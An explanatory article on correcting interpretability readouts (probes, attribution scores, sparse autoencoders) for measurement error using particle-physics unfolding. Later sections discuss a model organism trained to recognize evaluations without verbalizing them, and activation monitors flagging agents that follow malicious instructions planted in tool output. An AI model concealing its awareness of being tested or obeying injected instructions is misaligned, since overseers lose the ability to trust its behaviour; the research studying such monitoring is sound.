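# Correcting interpretability readouts for measurement error with methods from particle physics

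## How a detector distorts what it measures, and how physicists correct for it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition. A network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability methods condense these activations into a single number, such as a score for whether an answer is wrong or the share of an output that comes from one component. This number, called a readout, is a measurement. It can miss or blur part of what it is meant to measure, or include things that aren't there. Particle physicists have long worked with detectors that have the same faults. They measure how a detector distorts known inputs, then use the result to estimate the distribution that a perfect detector would have recorded. This estimation step is called unfolding.

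### Probes, attribution methods and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), one design pairs a probe for the answer a language model is about to give with a probe for the correct answer, and flags an error whenever the two disagree. The error detectors in that work reached 80 to 90% accuracy in the model's later layers. That accuracy is the basis for the claim that a model can hold information about the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by other researchers of the size of this effect, a 40% relative gap on factual questions between what hidden activations reveal and what the model's word probabilities reveal. A probe's misses and false alarms carry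 over directly into any estimate of the effect's size.

An attribution method assigns each internal component or input a share of the model's output. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that the model does not output these shares, so researchers have to measure them. They can patch one component at a time, replacing its activation and watching the output change, or use gradients to estimate many small effects at once. A typical claim is that a certain attention head (a component that moves information between words) "writes the refusal direction", the pattern of activation that goes with declining a request. A naive per-head calculation of what heads write returns a plausible number whether or not the model normalizes each block's output, but *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that it overstates the amount by about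 a factor of three in models that do.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The training objective given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the total size of the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. The penalty also lowers the activations of features that are clearly present, a distortion known as shrinkage. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that an SAE finds in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This suggests that fine-tuning introduced the feature, but they warn that the original may hold the same information in a rotated form that the method fails to match. An SAE can also miss a feature. For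 example, a "starts with S" feature may stay at zero on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction.

### The folding equation

A particle detector records collisions, which physicists call events. They usually want to measure a spectrum, which is the number of events at each value of some property, such as momentum. Schmitt (2016), in *Data Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, lists the reasons the recorded spectrum differs from the true one. The detector has limited efficiency, so it misses some events. Its precision is finite, so it records some events in the wrong bin of the histogram. Other processes produce background events that resemble the signal. Counts also fluctuate at random from one run to the next.

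Kuusela (2025), in *Introduction to Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, writes the effect of the detector, leaving background aside, as

g(s) = ∫ k(s,t) f(t) dt

Here t is the true value of the property, and f(t) is the true spectrum, the expected density of events at t. The recorded value is s, and g(s) is the expected density of recorded events at s. The response function k(s,t) is the probability that the detector registers an event of true value t, multiplied by the probability density of recording s if it does. The integral adds the contributions of all true values to the density at s. Computing g from f is called folding, and recovering f from g is called unfolding.

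In practice physicists mostly work with histograms, and the integral becomes a sum:

μ = Kλ + b, or, for each recorded bin i, μᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ λⱼ + bᵢ

The vector λ holds the expected number of true events in each true bin j, μ holds the expected counts in each recorded bin i, and b holds the expected background. K is the response matrix, whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the probability that an event truly in bin j is recorded in bin i. The entries in column j add up to the efficiency for that true bin, which is the share of its events that the detector records. The rest are lost. Physicists usually estimate K from simulated events whose true values they know. Kᵢⱼ also depends on how the true events are spread within bin j, because the detector may respond differently at the bin's two ends. A matrix estimated from one spectrum therefore may not be exactly right for another.

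Inversion is hard because different true histograms can produce nearly the same counts. Suppose a detector with a low bin and a high bin records 50% of events in the correct bin, records 40% in the wrong bin and misses 10%, and each bin also collects 50 background events. A true histogram of 1,000 low and 1,000 high events then gives expected counts of 950 and 950, while one of 1,200 and 800 gives 970 and 930. Counts near 950 fluctuate by about 31, their square root, so a single run can hardly distinguish the two histograms, although they differ by 200 events in each bin. Subtracting the background and inverting K, the matrix of these detection probabilities, gives the right answer on average, but with an uncertainty of about 220 events per bin.

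Blurring averages neighbouring bins together, which nearly erases the differences between them. Inverting the blur magnifies what remains of those differences, and it magnifies the noise by the same factor. The effect is especially large with many fine bins. In Kuusela's example, a histogram with hundreds of events per bin, the naive inverse swings between positive and negative values of the order of 10¹³. Practical methods therefore add regularization, which is extra information such as a preference for smooth answers. This makes the result more stable but can bias it.

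### Correcting a population, a single case, or a hypothesis

Unfolding corrects a distribution, but it does not reveal the true value of any one event. With newer machine-learning versions, physicists can publish the output as a collection of individual events, but these are still corrected "as an ensemble" (CERN Courier, *How to unfold with AI*, 2025).

A yes-or-no classifier shows the difference simply, because its response matrix has only two rows and two columns. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes a classifier that labels 11.3% of the sentences in manifestos, and 7.7% of those in news, as expressing a certain value. Correcting for its error rates changes these shares to 14% and 6%. The figures are consistent with a classifier that finds half of the true cases (a sensitivity of 50%) and wrongly flags one in twenty of the other sentences (a false positive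 rate of 5%). The correction raises the share for manifestos because the value is common enough there for misses to outnumber false positives. The value is rarer in news, so false positives outnumber misses and the correction lowers the share.

None of this identifies which sentences are mislabelled. With the same rates, a flagged sentence has a 62% probability of truly expressing the value if it comes from a manifesto, but only 39% if it comes from the news. Machine-learning researchers usually use "calibration" to mean making such probabilities trustworthy for single cases, so that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% have the property. The calibration holds for the prevalence, the true share of cases with the property, in the data used to calibrate. Anyone who applied the 62% from manifestos to news would conclude that each flagged news sentence probably expresses the value,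 even though most of them do not.

The computer scientist George Forman showed in 2008 that an analyst can reliably estimate the prevalence of positives in a population even when they are rare and individual records are classified inaccurately. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) draws on this result. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, already applies the correction to an automated judge's verdicts, though these are based on the text of the models' answers and not on activations.

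Physicists can often test a hypothesis without unfolding. They take the spectrum that a theory predicts, fold it through the detector's response and compare the result with the raw counts. For this reason, Kuusela calls it debatable to justify unfolding, as is usually done, by saying that it allows comparison with future theories. The CERN Courier gives the practical counterargument that physicists would have to run every new theory through the detector simulation, and that those outside the experiment who lack the detector's response can only use unfolded data.

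Interpretability has its own tests of this type. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain scan of a dead fish that appeared to show a response to pictures of people. In the paper's analogous experiment, a language model with random weights processed 300 film-review sentences, and a probe still predicted their sentiment from the activations with nontrivial accuracy. Comparing a probe's results with those from such a randomized network checks whether the probe has found anything that training put there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses a related problem, that a raw probe score has no scale of its own, by placing the score between a floor and a ceiling. Both checks are worth doing before any correction, but neither gives the number of cases that have the property. Even a probe that performs far better on the trained network than on the randomized one can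 get that number badly wrong.

### From the detector to the network

The parts of a physics measurement have the following counterparts.

| Particle physics | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| True event, with a definite momentum | A case (a prompt, a word position, a component) with its true value of the measurand, the quantity the readout should measure |
| Detector | The probe, attribution method or SAE, together with the layer and position where it reads |
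| Recorded spectrum | The histogram of readouts over many cases |
| Background | Readouts that something other than the measurand produces |
| Simulation | Inputs generated to a known specification and run through the model and the readout |
| Calibration beam, particles of known type and energy aimed at the detector | A model built to have a known property |

Background is a serious problem for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's internal registration that someone is testing it. These probes may respond to the layout of the prompt, because benchmark questions tend to share a format that ordinary requests lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports this for linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The closest equivalent to a calibration beam for this property is in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized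 Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which tests ten linear probes on a purpose-built model. The researchers built the probes and chose their layers on the base model, then froze them before applying them to the new model. This order matters because a physicist who retuned a detector during a beam test would learn little about how it behaves afterwards.

Two recent projects come close to the calibration half of the physics procedure. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) generates prompts around 188 constructs of the Python language, sampling what surrounds each construct at the rates found in a large body of real code. Wilam expresses each neuron's response in units of that neuron's ordinary spread and draws a second set of prompts to measure how much the reading varies by chance. Reblitz-Richardson checks instruments against positive controls, which are directions that should give a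 high reading. At one position in the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the controls scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold for random directions. A low reading at that position is therefore not evidence of absence. In response-matrix terms, the columns for "present" and "absent" are too similar there for any inversion to help.

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no published work that unfolds the readout of a probe, an attribution method or an SAE. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) comes closest. It treats the probabilities a language model gives to phrases as a distorted record of the probabilities of real-world states, learns the distortion from reference cases and inverts it. Dixon works with the model's outputs and makes no claim about its internal states.

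The analogy with physics is weakest in that interpretability often lacks both an agreed quantity to recover and a simulator of the measurement. Physicists agree that a particle had a momentum before it reached the detector, and they have tested their simulators for decades. The simulators are imperfect, and Schmitt counts the limited precision of K and b as a source of systematic uncertainty, which more data of the same sort will not reduce. Even so, physicists agree on what "true spectrum" means. In interpretability, Barez and colleagues list it as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, and *Dead Salmons* argues that, for common questions, a network's activations and outputs fit several incompatible explanations equally well.

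Two explanations of a network that predict the same activations and the same outputs pose a worse problem than a badly blurred histogram, because no number of prompts will separate them. In the two-bin example, K blurs the two candidates badly but still maps them to different expected counts, so a hundred times as many events would separate them clearly. Physicists cannot replay a collision, but interpretability researchers can easily rerun a network exactly, change one part of it, or randomize its weights. New interventions may separate explanations that more of the same data cannot.

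How much it matters that true values are missing depends on the readout. A probe for arithmetic errors can be calibrated against known true values, because anyone can check whether a sum is right. An attribution score can be checked against the measured effect of an actual intervention, once someone has decided which intervention counts. SAE features are the hardest case. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. If a feature exists in only one of the two dictionaries, it is unclear what true distribution unfolding should recover.

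## Deciding what a probe reading is supposed to measure

A response matrix has one column for each true value, so researchers must decide what the true values are before they can fill it in. This is easy for a particle's momentum but harder for a claim such as "the model represents the user's age", because the claim can refer to three different quantities.

### Predictable, decodable or used

A probe might read from a chatbot's activations whether the user is over 60. The age group may be predictable from the input text, so that a simple word-counting program could guess it. It may be decodable from the activations, so that the probe can recover it. Or the model may use it, so that changing how the activations encode age changes the answer. Testing the first claim requires conversations labelled with the users' real ages. Testing the second requires the same ages paired with activations,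 plus the text-only score for comparison. Age labels are not enough to test the third, which requires a record of how the model's answers change when someone alters its activations.

Correcting for the probe's errors does not turn one of these quantities into another. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 conversations come from users over 60, and that the model's answer depends on the user's age in 100 of those 400. The probe flags 90% of the 400 and 10% of the other 600, or 420 conversations in total. A researcher who has measured these two rates against users' real ages can correct the 420 to 400, the right number of conversations with older users. No amount of extra data of this kind would let the researcher estimate the 100 in which the answer depends on age, because the probe flags older users' conversations at the same rate whether or not the model uses the age.

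To get the 100, the researcher has to label the calibration cases by intervention. Against those labels, the same probe flags 90% of the cases in which the model uses the age and 37% of the others, and the correction gives 100. The two calculations use the same readouts and differ only in the response matrix, because each has a different measurand. The second matrix is also less stable, since the 37% changes with how many of the other conversations involve an older user whose age makes no difference to the answer.

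A probe can easily decode information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which remains in the activations although no later step uses it. A failed probe also doesn't show that information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Calling information "decodable" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies the kind of probe.

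A property that a probe can decode from a model's activations may also be predictable from the text alone. The model computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a property of the input than the input itself does. A perfect predictor that saw only the text would therefore match any probe. In practice, researchers compare the probe with a simple text-based predictor of their choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes a model's decision whether to intervene and compares the probes with a classifier based on word frequencies. The probes beat the classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned about the case, and substantially afterwards. Without this comparison, the early probe scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already decided.

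### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg turns this comparison into a scale. Most of the scores on it are R², the share of a target's variance that a predictor explains in new cases. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The researcher first declares the target T, a restricted set of simple inputs O, and the full input I. The reference points are then

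floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T | O) is the variance of the target that remains once O is known, and E averages it over cases. The floor is thus the R² of the best possible predictor that sees only the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible predictor that sees everything. A probe can score below the floor, but such a score is no evidence that the activations hold anything beyond the simple inputs. The normalized score

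U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers.

Garg tested the scale on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study i has a reported effect and a sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² that is not among the model's inputs. The best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and S1 is the sum of these weights. The probes read log S1 from the activations. Here O contains only the sampling variances, while I also contains the reported effects, whose scatter gives information about τ². Since the data are simulated, both reference points can be calculated exactly.

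On new data in which sampling variance dominated, the largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold and the raw R² for log S1 fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data contained less information about τ², so the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a result, U went from 0.78 to 0.82, an increase smaller than the variation between training runs. The probe probably recovered about the same share of the available information as before, so the higher error and lower R² need not mean that the model's internal representation had deteriorated.

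Headroom, the gap between the floor and the ceiling, can disappear in two ways. The floor rises when the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, and the ceiling falls when the input contains little information about that quantity. Most of the lost headroom in this experiment came from the falling ceiling.

Underestimating the ceiling inflates U. When Garg used only linear predictors, the estimated ceiling on the original data was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, but with the exact reference points the figure would be about 73%. A U close to 1 may therefore mean only that the ceiling predictor had the same limitations as the probe.

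### Four published claims against a text-only floor

Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models, taking the floor in each from a simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for most of these tasks, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A method that predicted better from the text would raise the floor and lower U further. The shares below are approximate because of these choices of floor and ceiling.

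| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 70 to 77% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | none distinguishable from zero |
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | none |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
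| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's age group (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 | too little headroom to tell |

The place-name probes come from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's work on the Llama-2 models. Spelling alone predicts a good deal about where in the world a place is, but the probes do much better. Within New York City, the probes do not do much better than spelling, and the names there often contain a borough or a number. The scores for the city therefore don't show whether the probes are reading an internal map or picking up clues in the spelling.

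The Othello rows concern a model trained on move sequences from a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. The floor is the accuracy obtained by recording which player placed each disc and ignoring the flips. A linear probe trained on absolute colours does no better than this floor. If the labels instead record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, a linear probe recovers nearly all the headroom. Both rows use the same model and type of probe, so whether the result supports the claim that the model tracks the board depends only on the choice of measurand.

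In some datasets of true and false statements, the wording alone reveals which statements are true. A classifier that sees only the words is 97 to 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe's success when trained and tested on them is little evidence that it measures truth. The same wording clues don't help in judging Spanish–English translations, so the success of probes trained on the number comparisons and tested on the translations is evidence that they measure truth.

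The fourth study used probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Every probe designed to read these attributes scored within the uncertainty of the text-only floor. But the conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, and the role-play made the attribute visible in the text, so the result neither establishes nor rules out an internal model of the user. Testing for one would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

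### Directions that decode well and do nothing

A probe that scores above the floor shows that a property can be decoded beyond what the simple inputs allow, but not that the model uses the property. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, and the weights together define a direction in activation space. Whether the model uses that direction depends partly on how researchers fit the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows why ordinary least squares, the most common fitting method, tends to choose a direction that the model ignores.

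They break the activations into principal components, which are directions along which the activations vary without being correlated with one another. The probe's weight on each one is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, var is the variance of those activations, and n is the number of cases. The penalty on large weights has strength λ, which is zero in ordinary least squares and positive in ridge regression.

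With 8,000 cases and a target with a variance of 1, a direction unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it by chance, roughly the direction's standard deviation divided by 89, the square root of 8,000. If that standard deviation is 0.001, the chance covariance is about 0.000011. Ordinary least squares divides this by the direction's variance, 0.000001, which gives a weight of about 11. A direction that does carry the target, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, gets a weight of only 0.5. The probe then points almost entirely along noise. This barely changes its predictions, because the weight of 11 multiplies activations of around 0.001, so the probe's accuracy does little to reveal the problem.

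With λ = 10,000, ridge regression adds 1.25 to each variance before dividing. The noise direction's weight drops to about 0.00001 and the useful direction's to 0.22. Dividing also magnifies noise in unfolding, where regularization is again the remedy.

The intervention test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Emneby and colleagues took the activations for one person, for example someone born in the 1920s, and replaced their component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The mean squared distance between the predicted decade and the second person's decade was 13.7 with the least-squares probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the best ridge probe. Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses a direction purely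 for its effect under intervention, reached 6.4. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from the direction it found, and the least-squares direction was 85 degrees from it.

The ranking reverses if the probes are judged only by how well they decode the data used to fit them. The least-squares probe then had the smallest error and the causally chosen direction had the largest. Testing on new prompts would have revealed the least-squares probe's weakness in Llama-2-7B, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. It would not have done so in the study's second network, a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process. There the least-squares probe decoded ten times better than ridge even on unseen sequences, yet steering along its direction had virtually no effect. Chance covariance cannot fully explain the result in that network, because the main analysis covered every possible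 sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues leave the origin of the covariance open.

Ridge regression removes one known fault, but it does not guarantee a direction that the model uses. The best ridge probe still left about half of the intervention error in Llama-2-7B, and the researchers chose λ by its intervention results on the same data they reported. They tested only one language model and only probes for continuous quantities, while most probes in use are yes-or-no classifiers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a related result for classifiers. Two sets of directions with quite different geometry sorted a medical model's failures into three types with nearly equal accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%, so accuracy did not show which direction to intervene on.

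### When a question has no single answer

Many interpretability claims are about a circuit, a set of components that produces some behaviour, rather than a single direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes several ways such claims can fail. The estimate may be noisy, or every available explanation may fit badly. Researchers may also measure one thing and claim another, as when they report that information is decodable as proof that the model uses it. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest failure, using the term for the problem mentioned earlier, where incompatible explanations fit equally well.

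Its smallest example has an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component still reproduces the output perfectly when the other is switched off, so three circuits fit: A, B, and the two together. Preferring the simplest circuit rules out the pair but gives no basis for choosing between A and B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

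When either of two components, A and B, can produce the output without the other, A's share of the output has no single true value for an attribution method to report. Removing A alone changes nothing, which suggests a share of 0. Removing A after B destroys the output, which suggests a share of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives one half. An unfolding that assumes one true share needs calibration cases labeled with that share, and researchers can't label them until they choose a definition. Collecting more data would only narrow the error bar around whichever value they adopted.

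Real networks show the same ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced a small network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for this ambiguity in pre-trained language models using two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the villain Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the first-step question often made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

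Such non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 less confident cases and 4 of 13 confident ones, but chose the dividing line between the two groups after seeing some of the results. Yavuz also identified the subsets from the model's scores for the two answers, and did not check them by letting the model write out its reply.

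This affects how to treat disagreement between analysts. Including the spread of their results in the uncertainty assumes that the spread is measurement error around one true circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varies seven analysis choices, acknowledges that this assumption may not hold for its own design. If each analysis picks one of many equally good circuits, the disagreement shows only which circuit each one picked. In the small example, an average over circuits A and B would describe neither.

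### Restoring a unique answer

Non-identifiability depends on the question, the network and the available evidence, so changing the question or the evidence can remove it. In the example with A and B, forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1. The explanation "B alone" predicts 0, so this result rules it out. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both components.

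A narrower question can have a unique answer if it asks for a different quantity. In the example, "Which circuit produces the output?" has three answers, while "How much does the output change if A is set to 0 and B is left alone?" has only one, which is that it doesn't change. Testing the circuits on fewer inputs makes the ambiguity worse. If the researcher tests them only on the input 0, an empty circuit that always outputs 0 also fits, so there are four candidates instead of three.

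*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a model can identify some quantities while leaving others unresolved. This supports much of what follows, because the number of conversations with older users has one true value even if a dozen circuits could explain how the model handles age. Correcting that number is legitimate as long as nobody presents the result as a finding about the mechanism.

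Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that every claim should name the quantity it estimates, the interventions it relies on and the set of explanations equally consistent with the evidence. In their refusal example, labelled prompts and a probe can support the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer. Changing that layer's activations can support the claim that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism.

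Whether a model "uses" a set of neurons can depend on which intervention defines "uses", so the claim should name the intervention. On questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, and the model's preference for the right answer weakened by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' values barely changed from one question to the next, so the model depended on their being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular country.

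Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find out which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves this possibility open but notes that the evidence still has to single out that algorithm. In a large network, it may be unclear which interventions would do so, because backup pathways can become active on only some inputs.

### A checklist for the measurand

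It is best to write down the following before looking at any probe scores. The birth-year experiment supplies the examples.

1. The cases, and where the probe reads them: prompts about people born from 1900 to 1999, at the last token of the name in layer 8.
2. The property and the source of the true label. The label here is the person's real birth year. The year the model believes would be a different measurand, and a probe that read a mistaken belief correctly would count as wrong under the first definition and right under the second.
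3. Whether the claim is that the property is predictable, decodable or used.
4. For a claim about decoding, the kind of probe and the simple inputs that set the floor, such as a linear probe compared with the spelling of the name.
5. For a claim about use, the exact intervention and the output it should change: swap the component along the probe's direction between two people, and record the predicted decade.
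6. The explanations that would still fit if the result came out as hoped. If there are several, the report of the result should list them all.

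## Measuring a probe's response on cases with known answers

Once researchers have decided what a probe should measure, they can fill in its response matrix using a calibration set, which is a set of cases with known true values. They run the probe on these cases exactly as they will use it later, with the same weights, layer, token position and thresholds. For each true level, they count how often the probe outputs each possible level. The calibration set should not include any cases used to train the probe, because a probe is usually more accurate on those cases than on new ones.

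### From counts to a response matrix

Suppose a probe grades a property as absent, weak or strong, and the calibration set has 100 cases at each true level.

| Probe reads | Truly absent | Truly weak | Truly strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Weak | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Strong | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Dividing each column by its total of 100 gives the response matrix K. Its columns are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

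The calibration set doesn't need the same shares of absent, weak and strong cases as the population of interest, because each column describes only cases of one true level. Researchers can therefore collect extra examples of a rare level. Dividing by row totals would lose this advantage, because the share of "strong" readings that are correct depends on the population, as it did for the flagged sentences in manifestos and news.

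Each entry has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the entry and n is the number of cases in its column. For an entry of 0.6 in a column of 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, so the true probability could plausibly be from 0.50 to 0.70. Halving the error takes 400 cases per level. Errors within a column are correlated, because a column that has too many cases in one row by chance must have too few in the others.

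The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but ten attempts at one task are not ten independent cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) stresses this for activation monitors, which are probes that raise an alarm when their score passes a threshold. If each attempt at a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one. An operator who reviews whole tasks needs the chance of at least one false alarm per task, and has to measure it on whole tasks because attempts at the same task are related.

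Gao also calculates the minimum number of harmless cases needed to set a threshold. If 5% of harmless cases would trigger an alarm, the chance that 59 independent cases trigger none is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. It therefore takes at least 59 independent cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is 5% or less, and at least 29 for a rate of 10% or less. One of Gao's four benchmarks had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it.

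### Where the true values come from

The best source of true values depends on the property being measured. People can label whether a prompt is harmful from its text, but they cannot see whether a model has recognized the prompt as a test. Synthetic tasks give exact answers, as in Garg's simulated meta-analyses, but a probe may respond differently to ordinary text. For a model's internal states, researchers can try to induce the state with an instruction, or train a model so that the state leaves a visible sign.

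Evaluation awareness would appear to rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 if the labels came from asking the models, but to fall if they came from a judge that reads the models' reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked both models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

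Neither kind of label establishes whether the model recognized a test during the original task. Asking the model about it may prompt the recognition, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The origin of a prompt is no more reliable, because some users of ordinary chat services try to break the model's safeguards, which can look like a test. A model may also mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

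### A model trained to mark the tests it recognizes

The model organism, a model trained to have a property so that others can study it, is an example of the fourth route. Qwen3.5-27B was first trained on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training on edited examples taught it to keep adding the sign but stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The sign then serves as a label for each prompt.

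They tested ten linear probes against this label. Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a real user and one announcing an evaluator. The other six came from the original model's reasoning, which a language-model judge had labelled for signs of awareness. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case with the sign higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

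| Prompts | Share of answers with § | AUC, best probe overall (from judged reasoning) | AUC, a probe from contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user conversations | 14.8% | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH, reasoning questions | 63.2% | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench, built to study evaluation awareness | 11.7% | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers, also built to study it | 4.8% | 0.527 | 0.443 |

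The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 and did no better than chance on two of the four sets. Its AUC of 0.931 on BBH is less impressive because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the next position tested, the start of the model's reasoning, the same probe's AUC fell to 0.427.

A response matrix requires a threshold and the share of cases in each group that score above it, which these AUCs don't provide. But an AUC of 0.512 suggests that the probe's scores are distributed almost identically whether or not the sign appears. The two columns of its matrix would then be nearly equal, and no correction could recover much information from the probe's scores.

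The poor scores may also reflect the label. The sign tends to appear on prompts where the original model remarks that it is looking at a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but it has a weak negative correlation (−0.09) with remarks that someone may be testing the model's behaviour. A probe that detected only suspicion of behavioural testing would score badly here even if it did so perfectly. Timing matters too, because the best results came from a position just before the reasoning began, and the model may recognize a test only later.

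The organism can also be used to check labels made by instruction. Telling it that it was under evaluation raised the share of answers with the sign from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling it that it was not under evaluation cut the share to below 1% on every set tested this way. But telling it that it was in deployment left the share at 98.3% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. If the sign is accurate, using "you are deployed" prompts as known negatives would mislabel almost every MMLU case.

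### Why the matrix depends on the cases

An entry of K depends on how the true cases are spread within their bin, as noted earlier. In the notation of the folding equation, it is

Kᵢⱼ = ∫ᵢ ∫ⱼ k(s,t) f(t) dt ds / ∫ⱼ f(t) dt

where the integrals run over recorded bin i and true bin j. The response function k belongs to the instrument, but f is the true spectrum that unfolding is supposed to find.

Suppose the "strong" level in the example covers moderate and extreme cases, and the probe classifies 45% of moderate cases and 75% of extreme cases as strong. If the calibration set has equal numbers of each, the entry is 0.60. In a population where 90% of strong cases are moderate, the correct entry is 0.48, although the probe has not changed. Physicists call the resulting error wide-bin bias.

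Physicists often choose wide bins to make unfolding more stable, but Stanley, Patil and Kuusela (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification for wide-bin unfolding*, show that even a slightly wrong assumption about the spectrum within the bins can make the stated uncertainties unreliable. They recommend unfolding with narrow bins, where that assumption hardly matters, and then adding neighbouring bins together. The narrow-bin estimates are very noisy, but the errors in neighbouring bins tend to have opposite signs, so much of the error cancels in the sum. To do the same with a probe, researchers need calibration cases labelled on a finer scale than the one they intend to report.

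A yes-or-no property is a very wide bin. One of Gao's monitors predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. At the strictest threshold, all its correct detections came from one of the four task groups, which used the workplace chat app Slack. A single sensitivity for all four groups would change with the share of Slack tasks, even if the monitor's response within each group stayed the same.

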